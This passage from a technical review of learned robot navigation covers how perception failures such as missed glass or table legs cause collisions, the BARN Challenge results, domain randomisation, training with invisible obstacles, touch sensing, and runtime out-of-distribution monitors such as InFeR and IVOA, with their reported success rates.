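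The opposite happened in the square, where the policy had fewer collisions when it used predicted speeds. The difference is too consistent across the eight training runs to dismiss as chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that the true limits change abruptly in a dense crowd, which makes them a less smooth guide.

Perception errors could also do harm where the false-safe rate was low. The office had one of the lowest rates but the largest gap in collisions. One reason is that Wu and colleagues measured the rates only in successful runs, which excluded any error that caused a collision. The rates also average over all 360 directions, whereas a collision may depend on only a few of them.

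The perception metrics were similarly misleading when VOP-Net's training data was halved. In the office, the false-safe rate stayed almost the same, at 8.3%, and so did the average collision rate. But the standard deviation of the collision rate between training runs doubled, from 6.9 to 13.8 percentage points. A developer who trained only one policy could easily have got a robot that collided much more often than average, with no sign of it in the perception metrics.

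### When caution stops the robot

Wu and colleagues also tested ORCA, a classical method that chooses the velocity closest to the desired one that is outside the velocity obstacles. They gave ORCA the exact position and velocity of every obstacle. In the office, it collided in 8.8% of runs and ran out of time in 43.5%. With twice as much time, timeouts fell to 24.9% and collisions rose to 13.1%, perhaps because longer runs give moving obstacles more chances to hit the robot. In the more open forest, ORCA timed out in 3.6% of runs with the normal time limit.

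A learned policy can get stuck in the same way. Training penalized one variant of VOP-Nav for unsafe speeds, but the policy never received the predicted safe speeds as input. It timed out in 46.7% of office runs, compared with 4.0% for the complete system. The penalty made the policy cautious, but it had no input showing when caution was unnecessary.

Of 15 outdoor runs on the real robot, one timed out when the robot waited in an extremely narrow passage, and two ended in collisions, mainly because of errors in the robot's estimate of its own position and velocity. Such errors fall outside the three levels because the robot can have correct obstacle distances and still be wrong about where its goal is or how fast it is moving.

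### Results from the BARN Challenge

The BARN Challenge tests complete systems on real robots in tighter spaces than most of the studies above. All teams use the same wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal with a top speed of 2 m/s and a laser scanner that measures distances in one horizontal plane over 270°. The obstacles are cardboard boxes, which are upright, opaque and easy for a laser to detect, so the challenge does not test how robots handle glass, thin legs or overhanging tabletops.

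Xiao and colleagues report the results of the 2026 contest, held in Vienna in June. At most three successful runs per team counted on each of the three courses.

| Team | Successful runs counted | Average time compared with a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 7 of 9 | 5.1 times |
| EW-Glab | 5 of 9 | 2.9 times |
| Team Robo | 3 of 9 | 2.6 times |
| UFAM + INDT | 0 of 9 | no successful runs |

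Before its timed runs on each course, a team had to attempt the course once without adjusting its software to it. Only one of these 12 attempts succeeded. The organisers recorded 17 successes in 72 attempts overall, including these 12.

Scores in simulation predicted these results poorly. The four finalists had scored between 0.45 and 0.4975 in the simulated qualifier, out of a maximum of 0.5. UFAM + INDT scored 0.48 in simulation and then failed every physical run. Another team with a similar score withdrew because it could not get its software working on the real robot.

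All four finalists in both 2025 and 2026 used classical planners without machine learning, so a range-prediction network cannot have caused their failures. The boxes also make large sensor errors unlikely. Planning, control and poorly chosen settings probably explain most of the failures, though other problems contributed. In 2025, sensor noise and sparse sampling in the planner may have kept one team's robot from finding narrow gaps. In 2026, wireless interference cut EW-Glab off from its robot for most of its time on the third course, where it had no successful runs.

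Xiao and colleagues argue that such tight courses favour classical systems, partly because engineers can inspect and adjust them. The rules probably add to this advantage, because teams had 20 to 25 minutes on each course to adjust their software between runs, which is enough to change a safety margin but hardly enough to retrain a policy.

The finals provide no direct comparison because no learned system took part in either year. LiCS-KI, a learned system that won in 2024, qualified again in 2025 but missed the finals because a team member was ill. In the 2026 simulated qualifier, the organisers' two learned baselines scored higher than the classical baselines but lower than the seven best entries.

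## How far does more varied training help?

Many of the failures described so far happened because the simulator lacked something, such as walls in an early version of ABS, overhanging boxes in REASAN, and glass in almost every system. The obvious remedy is to add what was missing. Domain randomisation goes further by randomly choosing as many of the simulator's settings as possible for each run, such as the positions of obstacles, the strength of sensor noise and the delay before a command takes effect. Researchers hope the real world will then resemble one more of these random variations.

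Training looks for the network parameters θ with the lowest average loss:

minimise over θ: average of loss(θ, s), with s drawn from q

Here s is one combination of settings, and q is the distribution the engineers chose. A combination that makes up 0.1% of the draws gets 0.1% of the weight, and one that q never produces gets none. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomisation can help when the real system falls within or near the variations used in training, but it guarantees nothing for arbitrary conditions. Engineers therefore have to think of a failure before they can include it, because varying the noise on an opaque door, for example, does not simulate a glass one.

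### Harder rooms

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Free Humanoid Traversal in Cluttered Indoor Scenes*, trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to step over objects, crouch under them and squeeze between them. They cut 139 blocks, each 5 m by 5 m, from a large collection of digital furnished rooms. Because such rooms rarely contain tight clutter, the researchers also generated 216 artificial scenes in which rough, randomly rotated boxes rise from the floor, hang from the ceiling and leave only narrow gaps. They trained specialist policies on these scenes, then trained a single policy to imitate the specialists.

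They tested this approach in 30 artist-designed rooms that were not in the training data. A run counted as a success if the robot came within 10 cm of its goal in 5 seconds without touching anything.

| Training scenes | Success, 15 easy rooms | Success, 15 hard rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Furnished rooms only | 62.0% | 1.2% |
| Plus some moderate artificial scenes | 78.6% | 12.3% |
| Plus all moderate artificial scenes | 83.1% | 26.4% |
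| Plus difficult artificial scenes instead | 95.2% | 66.7% |

Training only in realistic rooms did almost nothing to prepare controllers for hard ones. Making the artificial scenes harder helped most, without reducing performance in easy rooms.

These improvements are mainly in the policy. The simulator supplied the obstacles' shapes and positions with some noise, so the test shows that the robot learned to move through tight spaces when it knew roughly where everything was. This training does not make the robot better at detecting obstacles missing from its map, such as a table leg.

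### Noisier laser scans

*RangeNav* varies the sensor readings as well as the scenes. Before any policy training, its network learns to reconstruct clean scans from corrupted versions of about 144,000 simulated LiDAR scans. The software corrupts them by shifting whole rows of beams together, adding noise that grows with distance and near the edges of objects, deleting single readings and blanking out entire patches.

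Blanking out patches imitates a black cabinet that returns no light fairly well. The software also adds false returns from thin poles and bars near the sensor, to imitate parts of the robot or its load. But a network that learns to ignore thin objects close to the sensor might also ignore a real chair leg, and the published tests don't settle whether it does.

The experiments also don't show how much the noise helps, because they didn't include a version trained on clean scans. They do show that the training targets matter a great deal. One version learned only to reconstruct scans, while another also learned to label the type of surface each beam hit and to predict an overhead map of free and blocked ground.

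| Test environments | Reconstruction only | With labels and map |
|---|---|---|
| Same types as in policy training | 63.4% | 95.5% |
| Four unfamiliar, more realistic scenes | 49.4% | 73.2% |

The difference was largest in an environment with pits, where success rose from 26.8% to 92.1%. Few beams reach hazards below the height of the sensor, so these hazards barely affect the average reconstruction error. In a separate comparison, a larger network reconstructed scans more accurately than the standard one (a loss of 0.028 instead of 0.047), but the robot reached its goal in only 70.5% of runs instead of 92.4%. Even the best version succeeded much less often in the unfamiliar scenes, though these may be harder. Success rates were not reported for the trials on a real robot in crowds, darkness and construction sites.

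### Adding disturbances in stages

Some disturbances arise outside the sensor. Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, first trained a policy in a clean simulation with more and more obstacles, then continued the training with five disturbances:

- random noise on obstacle distances, obstacle motion and the robot's own position and speed;
- a 30% chance that the policy receives no information about a moving obstacle;
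- a delay of up to 0.1 s in the inputs;
- a delay of up to 0.04 s in the commands;
- a robot that responds up to 40% more weakly or strongly than normal.

They based the 30% on a cautious estimate of how often their real detector fails, and they based the delays on measurements and estimates from their own system.

In a policy trained only in the clean simulation, missing obstacles alone lowered the success rate by more than 5 percentage points at every obstacle density, and each of the other disturbances alone lowered it by about 1 to 3 points. All the disturbances together lowered it by more than 10 points, and by more than 15 in the densest scenes.

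The benefit of the extra training depended on the network. One version of the policy used only the current readings. Another used a Transformer that also received the positions and speeds of moving obstacles, sampled every half second over the last two seconds. The table shows their success rates, averaged over three obstacle densities, in tests with all five disturbances.

| Policy | Trained with disturbances | Static scenes | Scenes with moving obstacles | Overall |
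|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current readings only | no | 99.3% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
| Current readings only | yes | 68.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| With recent history | no | 99.7% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| With recent history | yes | 99.9% | 88.3% | 94.1% |

Using past readings might help a policy judge whether a path is clear. If a person is in the robot's path 20% of the time and the detector misses a person 30% of the time, then a single reading that shows nobody leaves a 7% chance that someone is there. After five such readings, the chance falls to 0.06%, provided the misses are independent. A robot whose policy uses past readings can therefore proceed with little risk, while one whose policy uses only the current reading must either hesitate or accept a higher risk. Real misses tend to come in runs, however, so the benefit is smaller than this calculation suggests.

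This does not explain why the policy without history did so badly in static scenes, where there were no people to overlook. Xu and colleagues offer no explanation. The best policy beat the simplest one by only 1.2 points, though it steered about twice as smoothly.

For a cluttered room, the most important limitation of Xu and colleagues' training is that only moving obstacles could vanish from the sensor readings. Static obstacles had only random noise added to their distances, and ordinary noise does not reproduce the error of missing a table leg at 1 m and measuring the wall at 4 m instead. The policy was also indecisive in gaps with less than 10 to 20 cm of clearance on each side, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the wide 10° spacing between its rays. They used the same policy to fly a drone and walk a Unitree Go2 through real rooms, but report no success rates.

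### Choosing inputs that change less

Engineers can choose policy inputs that differ less between simulation and reality, instead of making the simulation more varied. Ray distances, for example, don't depend on the colour of a cabinet, and they stay the same if the robot and the whole room move 10 m east. *Before We Adapt* (2026) tested the effect of moving the room, using agents that learn to predict the results of their own moves. When a simulated room kept its layout but moved to new coordinates, predictions based on distances stayed much more stable than those based on position and direction.

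Xue and colleagues tested their choice of input on a real robot. Their policy receives neither images nor distances. The software builds a map from LiDAR scans and calculates a potential field, a set of arrows that point towards the goal and away from obstacles:

U = η × (length of the shortest free path to the goal) + repulsion

repulsion = ½ ξ (1/d − 1/d₀)² if d < d₀, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, d₀ is the distance at which repulsion begins, and η and ξ set the strength of each part. The arrows point in the direction in which U falls fastest. The policy receives the arrows at 13 points on the robot's body, with more weight on the pelvis and on body parts close to a collision.

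They compared this policy with two others that had learned from the same specialists but received a more detailed map. Across four real obstacle courses with five runs each, the policy with arrows succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, the one that received a grid of occupied cells in 8, and the one that received maps of obstacle heights in 9.

In simulated versions of three of these courses, a policy using height maps succeeded in 92% to 97% of runs, almost as often as one using arrows. On the real courses, a policy using height maps succeeded in 7 of 15 runs and one using arrows in 14. The policies tested in simulation were trained differently, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that most of the gap between height maps and arrows came from moving from simulation to the real world.

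Xue and colleagues suggest that the field smooths out small errors in the map. This is plausible for a rough surface, because a 2 cm bump changes d by at most 2 cm. But a stray point in open space can become the nearest obstacle and push the robot away. A missing obstacle is worse, because the shortest path may lead through it.

A simple input can also leave out something the robot needs. In *Depth Matters*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2025) trained 20 small steering networks on about 100,000 images recorded while a person drove a model car, then let the most promising networks drive. None of the colour-only networks they tested completed five laps without a crash, but some that also used depth did. One of the successful designs had not been among the best on the recorded data. The experiment shows that depth helps with steering, but because both training and testing used a physical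 car, it does not show whether depth images transfer better from a simulator.

### What remains when the distances are familiar

A policy can fail in a new layout even when it receives the same kind of distance readings in training and testing. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, measured this with a simulated Unitree Go1 that receives 64 LiDAR distances. AI agents designed and ran most of the experiments. Every policy trained in a 30 m by 30 m room with an average of 36 cylinders, and the tests used between 9 and 144. In preliminary tests, changing the shape or size of the obstacles or the size of the room lowered success by less than 10 percentage points. The highest obstacle density lowered it by tens of points.

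The main score is an average of the success rates at six densities, weighted toward the denser ones. The starting policies scored between 63 and 86. The two that learned by trial and error in the simulator did best, while one that applied reinforcement learning to recorded runs scored lowest. One policy trained to imitate a path planner scored 78.7. The agents traced its weakness to the planner, which had turned to avoid obstacles but had never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. With new demonstrations that included braking and sidestepping, the score rose to 91.0.

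The same kind of demonstrations did not help a policy that outputs points along a path instead of velocities. It scored 8.1 in a single training run because the software that followed the path could only turn and move forward. More varied training data could not have helped, since the robot could not carry out the demonstrated movements.

That conclusion should also hold for real robots, because it follows from how the controller works, but the scores would probably be different. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about real robots, their obstacles are all cylinders, and most of the starting scores come from a single training run. All the policies received the same 64 distances, so the study shows how much can go wrong after the input has been chosen, but not which input is best.

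### Training with invisible obstacles

It isn't possible to simulate every cause of a perception failure, but many of them leave an obstacle missing from the robot's map. In *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated this effect directly. They trained a navigation policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and made half of the obstacles and pits invisible, so the map showed free ground where the robot would still bump into an obstacle or fall into a pit.

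To detect collisions, the policy receives the forces in the robot's joints, its acceleration and the positions of its legs, along with a map of the surrounding 3 m by 3 m area. It learned to back off and sidestep after a bump. The researchers also varied the shape of the robot's simulated body so that contact occurred in different places.

Jin and colleagues trained the policy using the critic, a second network used during training to estimate how well the robot is doing. The critic had the complete map, and training pushed the policy's internal summary of the situation towards the critic's. Leaving out this step made the results worse in every test scene. A common alternative, having the policy imitate a teacher with complete information, would not work here because a teacher that knows about every obstacle never bumps into one and so cannot demonstrate what to do after a collision.

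They compared the policy with an identical one trained with all obstacles visible, and with a classical planner.

| Obstacles visible in the test | Trained with half invisible | Trained with all visible | Classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 100% |
| 50% | 92.0% | 54.0% | 61% |
| 0% | 84.0% | 33.3% | 53% |

With no obstacles visible, the policy trained on failures still reached its goal in 84.0% of runs. Its body touched obstacles for roughly half a second per run, compared with nearly five seconds for the policy trained with full visibility. With no pits visible, its success rate was 93.0%, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with full visibility and 57% for the planner.

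These results come from three training runs per policy, and the differences at 50% and 0% are far too large to be due to chance. The planner's perfect score at 100% may be partly due to its larger 8 m by 8 m map. On the real robot, the policy got around obstacles without perceiving them, while the planner always got stuck in front of them. Jin and colleagues give no success rates for these trials.

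This approach can deal with both sensor-level and network-level failures, because it doesn't matter whether glass, darkness or a poor network removed the obstacle from the map. However, the policy failed when the map contained unfamiliar kinds of noise, which the researchers say are hard to model because they depend on the sensors and the mapping software. Phantom obstacles can also keep the robot from its goal. Contact cannot correct this error, because the policy always avoids places that the map marks as blocked, so the robot never enters them.

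### Locating obstacles by touch

A robot can sidestep after a bump without knowing what it hit. In *PROBE*, Ramesh, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to infer what the robot had touched. A Unitree Go1 with no camera or laser scanner walks along a corridor 4 m long and 2 m wide. A Transformer uses the history of the robot's position, joint movements and motor torques to estimate where each box in the corridor is, how large it is and whether it can move. If the robot pushes one box into another, the network can also estimate the position of the second, which a camera might not have seen.

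The researchers scored each estimated box outline by dividing the area it shares with the true outline by the total area the two cover. For a square box 60 cm wide, an estimate of the right size scores 0.5 if it is 20 cm too far to one side and 0.2 if it is 40 cm too far.

| Box | Overlap in simulation | Overlap on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed box | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| One movable box | 0.47 | 0.27 |
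| Three boxes: the movable one | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Three boxes: the two fixed ones | 0.43 and 0.40 | 0.21 and 0.20 |

These estimates are accurate enough for a robot to tell roughly where something blocks its way, but much too coarse for planning a path through a narrow gap. The last two rows are based on only five real runs. Ramesh and colleagues point out that real boxes, unlike the simulated ones, have uneven weight and friction. They tested only boxes. The robot did not use the estimates to steer, so the experiments don't show whether doing so would reduce later collisions.

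### When touching an obstacle is acceptable

Whether contact is harmless depends largely on speed. Ramesh and colleagues limited their robot's speed commands to 0.4 m/s because it tended to fall when it hit an obstacle at higher speeds. A 12 kg robot moving at 0.4 m/s has about 1 joule of kinetic energy. At 3.1 m/s, the top speed of the ABS robot, it has 58 joules.

A robot that relies on touch must already be moving slowly when it hits something. Because it cannot predict which obstacles it will miss, it has to move slowly wherever it might miss one, which is almost everywhere in a cluttered room with glass and thin furniture legs.

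The safety of detecting obstacles by touch also depends on the obstacle. A slow bump against a wall or a heavy cabinet does no harm, but the same bump could knock over a floor lamp, and a robot should not rely on bumping into a small child to detect one. A robot can safely use a foot to probe a pit it cannot see only if it can recover from the missed step, which rules out the top of a staircase. Contact is most useful as a last resort for a slow, light robot among sturdy objects, and even then it can only limit the damage from a collision that has already begun.

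### Does robustness lower ordinary performance?

An early warning about the cost of robustness came from Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. Adversarial training replaces random disturbances with the worst ones possible:

minimise over θ: average over examples (x, y) of the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y), with no part of δ larger than ε

Here x is the input, y is the correct answer, and δ is a disturbance that is usually too small for a person to notice. Lechner and colleagues also extended the method to broader safety requirements. They trained a mobile robot to follow a person from about 1 m away. One network recognised gestures in camera images, and another turned LiDAR scans into motor commands.

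The ordinarily trained networks performed best in the real world, although specially constructed inputs could make the robot crash. The robust networks were provably immune to such inputs but performed significantly worse, and stricter robustness requirements generally reduced performance further. The researchers' theory suggests this is partly because, under certain assumptions, a network that must keep its errors small in the protected regions has larger average errors elsewhere.

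A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether larger networks and newer training methods solve the problem. Across 456 models and three tasks, these brought small improvements, but the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. In one task, networks learned to steer a simulated car from summer and winter images, but none of the adversarially trained ones could handle autumn or night images.

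Small worst-case disturbances are a poor model of most perception failures in a room. When a camera misses a table leg, a few pixels change enormously and the rest stay the same. These results therefore raise a concern about one training method, but they don't show whether more varied training has the same drawback.

Later work on domain randomisation has found that the amount of variation matters, though most of this work varies the robot's mechanics, such as its mass and friction, rather than its perception. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s after training with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with medium ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. The researchers had tuned the medium ranges for this robot, so their better result is unsurprising.

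*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) similarly reports that a little randomisation often helped but more could undo the gain, depending on the task and the algorithm. One likely reason is that a policy trained across very different conditions learns to move cautiously in all of them. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) reports that very broad randomisation ranges can also slow learning.

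For perception, the evidence is more mixed. In the experiments with invisible obstacles, the robot's success rate when all obstacles were visible stayed the same within the margin of error, though it took 0.4 s longer on average to reach its goal among obstacles and 1.3 s longer among pits. Training the humanoid in difficult scenes even improved its results in easy rooms. But the NavRL++ policy without history did much worse after training with disturbances, even when tested with those same disturbances.

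One explanation that fits these results is that training on a failure does little harm to performance if the policy can detect the failure, for example from a bump or a recent reading that showed the obstacle. Without such a clue, the policy has to treat every path that looks clear as possibly blocked, and that caution worsens its performance even when its perception is working.

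## Can a robot tell that its perception is failing?

Varied training cannot prepare a network for everything in a real room, so engineers can add a runtime monitor, a component that estimates during operation whether the perception or the policy is reliable. Most monitors reduce each reading to one number, an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Different monitors' scores measure different things, so they miss different failures.

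### How the main scores work

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. If engineers train it on the perception network's training images, it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score compares the image x with the rebuilt copy x̂:

score = average over all pixels of (x − x̂)²

This average can hide a small obstacle. Suppose a camera like FutureRay's is 2 m from a table leg and 4 m from the wall behind it. If the leg is 3 cm thick and 70 cm tall, it covers about 22 of the 14,400 pixels. An autoencoder that replaces the leg with wall gets those pixels wrong by 2 m, but this raises the score only as much as an 8 cm error on every pixel would.

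Autoencoders can also miss large obstacles. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) found that they struggle to detect a blocked path when the view contains little detail. A plausible reason is that a blank surface is easy to reconstruct, even if no training image showed one so close.

Another score uses the perception network's own features, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. In the ABS system, these could be the 512 averages that ResNet-18 produces for each depth image. Engineers calculate the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these features over the training set. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far the features z of a new image are from the training data:

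score = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The covariance makes a shift count for more where the training data varies little. A shift of 0.5 in a single feature scores 0.5 if that feature's standard deviation is 1, but 5 if it is 0.1. The score can miss failures because a network keeps mainly the features that were useful in training. If the network blends a thin leg into the wall, z may be almost the same with or without the leg, so the score stays low even though the output is wrong.

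Engineers could apply the same formula to the 11 ray distances to look for policy-level failures. A single short ray between long ones would get a high score even if the distances are correct, because that pattern is nearly absent from the ABS policy's training.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The score measures how much their estimates disagree. If five networks estimate the distance to a furniture leg as 1.0, 1.4, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0 m, the standard deviation is 1.3 m, which is a clear warning. But if a glass door stands in front of a wall 4 m away, all five may miss the door and estimate between 3.9 and 4.1 m, because their training data included no glass.

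*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) tested such a score, the variance of predicted collision probabilities, in simulation. The variance was higher in each of four new scenarios than on training data, and a planner that used it had fewer collisions than one that ignored it. Ensembles need extra computing time, which is often scarce on a moving robot.

### A robot that became cautious in unfamiliar places

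*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) gave an early demonstration of an autoencoder on a real robot, a model race car that had learned to drive through a hallway with a collision-avoidance network. When the autoencoder reconstructed the camera image well, the car relied on the network. Otherwise, it switched to a cautious default behaviour.

The car drove 50% faster in familiar surroundings than with the cautious behaviour alone. In unfamiliar surroundings, it drove at the cautious behaviour's pace while gathering new training data. In a thesis from the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter reports that the system could start with no training and gradually extend the range of places familiar to it.

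False alarms do little harm in this design because they only slow the robot down. However, the cautious behaviour protects the robot only if it does not rely on the same faulty readings.

*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) argues that a stand-alone autoencoder also reacts to details that don't matter for steering, such as the shape of clouds or the colour of shop signs. It proposes checking only the parts of the image that influence the steering network.

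### Learning to predict the camera's mistakes

Unlike these scores, *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) learns from actual errors. It trains a separate network to predict where a stereo camera's obstacle detector will go wrong, an approach the paper calls introspective vision.

Researchers mounted a Kinect depth sensor next to the stereo cameras on a Clearpath Jackal and drove the robot by joystick for 1.4 km, indoors and outdoors. For many points on the floor ahead, software compared whether each system detected an obstacle within 10 cm. It treated the Kinect as correct and labelled the matching patch of the camera image as a correctly detected obstacle, correctly detected free space, a false-safe error or a false-unsafe error. This gave about 6 million labelled patches without manual labelling.

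The second network learned to predict the outcome from the patch alone, so once it is trained, a robot can use it without a Kinect. To estimate how certain each prediction was, Rabiee and Biswas ran the network 20 times with random parts switched off and measured how much the predictions varied. On new recordings, the network predicted the right outcome about 90% of the time. When they discarded the least certain 30% of patches, accuracy rose to more than 96%.

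The predictions also helped to explain the errors. The most common causes were reflections and dark edges at the bottom of walls. Rabiee and Biswas then retrained the network for a different stereo method, and it learned that method's errors instead. In one scene, both methods mistook a reflection on the floor for an obstacle, but only the original method missed a blank wall. Each network correctly predicted the errors of the method it was trained for.

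This approach can detect familiar-looking inputs that cause errors, which novelty scores cannot do, but it is limited by the sensor that supplies the labels. A Kinect measures depth with infrared light and also has trouble with glass, so if both sensors miss a pane, the software labels the patch as correctly detected free space. The experiment tested only prediction, and the robot did not use the warnings to steer.

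### When unusual and dangerous are different things

A novelty score is useful to a robot only if unusual readings tend to precede failures. In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) compared several scores on a wheeled Clearpath Husky driving off-road. At five new sites, they collected 142 events in which a person took control to prevent a failure. Three annotators marked when continuing first looked unsafe, and an alarm counted only if it came between that moment and the takeover. Each method was allowed ten false alarms per hour.

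A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance of visual features caught 20 of 50 events at a site where bushes and tree trunks visibly blocked the way. At the other four sites, where the ground mostly looked passable but sloped dangerously, it caught only 4 of 92.

Kang and Seo's own alarm detected 40 of 50 events at the first site and 45 of 92 at the other sites. It was trained on 163 earlier events in which people had taken control, so, like IVOA, it had examples of what goes wrong. At the three sites where people drove the robot, its detection rate levelled off at about 60%, no matter how many false alarms were allowed. Kang and Seo suggest that the remaining events involved hazards that were rare in training.

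The hazards were slopes and ditches rather than table legs, so the percentages do not apply to a living room, but the results do show that a hazard can look ordinary.

### Judging the task instead of the input

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) argue that a monitor should react only to changes that make the robot perform worse. If wall colour doesn't affect how well a policy performs, new paint should not trigger an alarm.

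Their method gives each run a cost between 0 and 1. During training, it calculates an upper bound on the policy's average cost in environments like the training ones, which holds with a chosen probability such as 99%. The robot then performs n runs in the new place. If the average cost there is higher than the bound by τ, the probability of a result at least this bad in a place no harder than the training environments is at most

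p = exp(−2nτ²)

For example, suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and a clean run 0, with a bound of 0.1. Four collisions in ten runs give p = 0.17, which is inconclusive. Five give p = 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the method classifies the place as OOD. A similar test can show that a place is no harder than the training environments. If neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown".

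Farid and colleagues compared this task-based test with two common input-based scores, which treat low confidence in the policy's chosen manoeuvre as a sign of novelty. A simulated drone flew among obstacles arranged differently from those in training but no harder to avoid. The input-based scores flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets as out-of-distribution, while the task-based test flagged 0.1%.

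The reverse happened with a real drone when Farid and colleagues switched on a fan that blew at up to 5 m/s. With the fan at full strength, their test classified the conditions as OOD after ten flights. Wind does not appear in a depth image, so no score based on that image could have detected it. However, the test is not especially sensitive, because ten flights through gaps narrower than those in training were not enough for it to reach a result.

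The main objection is that the robot must perform badly before the alarm goes off. In the example above, even the earliest possible alarm comes after two runs and two collisions. Farid and colleagues partly address this by using clearance as the cost, so that near misses count, and they suggest that future versions could use predicted costs.

But a robot usually measures clearance with the same sensor that may be failing. If its camera misses a table leg, the robot records a large clearance and the run looks safe. The drone experiments could not reveal this problem because software generated the depth images from obstacle positions supplied by a motion-capture system.

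Agia describes a monitor for robot arms that needs no examples of failure. It checks whether the policy's behaviour is consistent over time and whether the task is progressing. A mobile robot heading steadily for an undetected glass door would probably pass both checks until it hit the glass.

### InFeR: detection inside the policy

InFeR builds the monitor into a policy that learns to navigate by imitating a human driver. An ordinary policy of this kind has an encoder, which turns the camera image into a list of numbers z, and a decoder, which turns z into a motion command. InFeR adds two small layers so that the encoder produces a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in z. It then trains the whole policy again on the same recordings, with this loss:

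loss = error in the imitated action + β × KL

KL = ½ × sum of (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL term measures how far the encoder's output is from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and training penalizes this distance. The encoder has to move away from the bell curve to pass on information, so it learns to do this only where the information helps predict the driver's action. The grain of a wooden floor does not help, so the policy learns to ignore it.

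After training, KL is the OOD score. A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to it, while one with μ = 3 and σ = 1 adds 4.5. Training pulls familiar images towards the bell curve but doesn't do this for unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliar images tend to score higher, though this isn't guaranteed. Wang and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration, using scores from recordings held out of training.

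When an alarm occurs, a technique called Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that raised the KL score. It calculates how strongly each feature map in the encoder's last layer influences the score, then adds up the maps, weighted by their influence.

The software divides the heat map into left, centre and right. If the cause of the alarm is on the left or right, the robot turns the other way. Otherwise, it backs up by replaying its recent actions in reverse. If the alarm continues after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and asks for help.

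Wang and colleagues tested this on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, with 20 trials for each type of failure. A trial counted as handled if the robot recovered or, where recovery was impossible, asked for help. For comparison, they also tested a version that chose its recovery movements at random instead of using the heat map.

| Staged failure | Detected | Handled with heat map | Handled with random movements |
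|---|---|---|---|
| Black camera images | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dead end | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Pocket with a nearby way out | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The heat map clearly helps, especially with moving obstacles, which leave the robot little time to correct a wrong turn. In the pockets, though, stray hot spots sometimes steered the robot back in. The robot also completed a 300 m route through a cluttered indoor plaza and a park without human help, backing out of clutter and turning away from a railing. Adding the monitor had little effect on ordinary navigation, where success stayed at 90% in one task and fell from 90% to 80% in another.

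Every trial in the table contained a failure, so these results can't be used to measure false alarms. To measure them, Wang and colleagues compared InFeR with autoencoders and other detectors on 180 recordings, half of them uneventful. InFeR gave the best balance of detections and false alarms. An autoencoder scored by reconstruction error raised false alarms at fine textures, but the same autoencoder did better with a KL score, so part of InFeR's advantage comes from the choice of score.

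InFeR also gave false alarms. The version that did best overall was sensitive to chairs and tables and sometimes raised the alarm before there was a problem. This matters a great deal in a furnished room, where a chair or table is nearly always in view. The staged failures also cover only part of the problem. Black images are an obvious sensor-level failure, and dead ends mainly challenge the policy. A table leg that perception misses in an otherwise normal view is much harder to detect.

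### How well LiDAR detectors do

Researchers have tested OOD detectors for LiDAR mostly on roads. A review by Li and colleagues lists 21 datasets for evaluating OOD detection, covering driving, medicine, remote sensing and industry, but none for indoor navigation.

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement on the driving benchmark STU. The benchmark's recordings come from a 128-beam LiDAR and include objects that do not belong on a road, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. An ordinary network has to assign every point to a known class, so it may label an armchair as road surface, which is a false-safe error.

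The method creates artificial hazards for training by raising random patches of road into smooth bumps. It also learns to correct the score for class imbalance, since some classes, such as road and buildings, have far more points than others. The table gives results on the STU test set. Average precision summarises what share of the flagged points are truly anomalous across all possible thresholds.

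| Detector | Average precision | Ordinary points flagged when 95% of anomalous points are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Distribution Prior | 61.31% | 3.30% |
| Deep ensemble | 5.17% | 58.05% |
| Largest raw class score | 0.95% | 81.49% |
| Random parts switched off | 0.11% | 82.37% |

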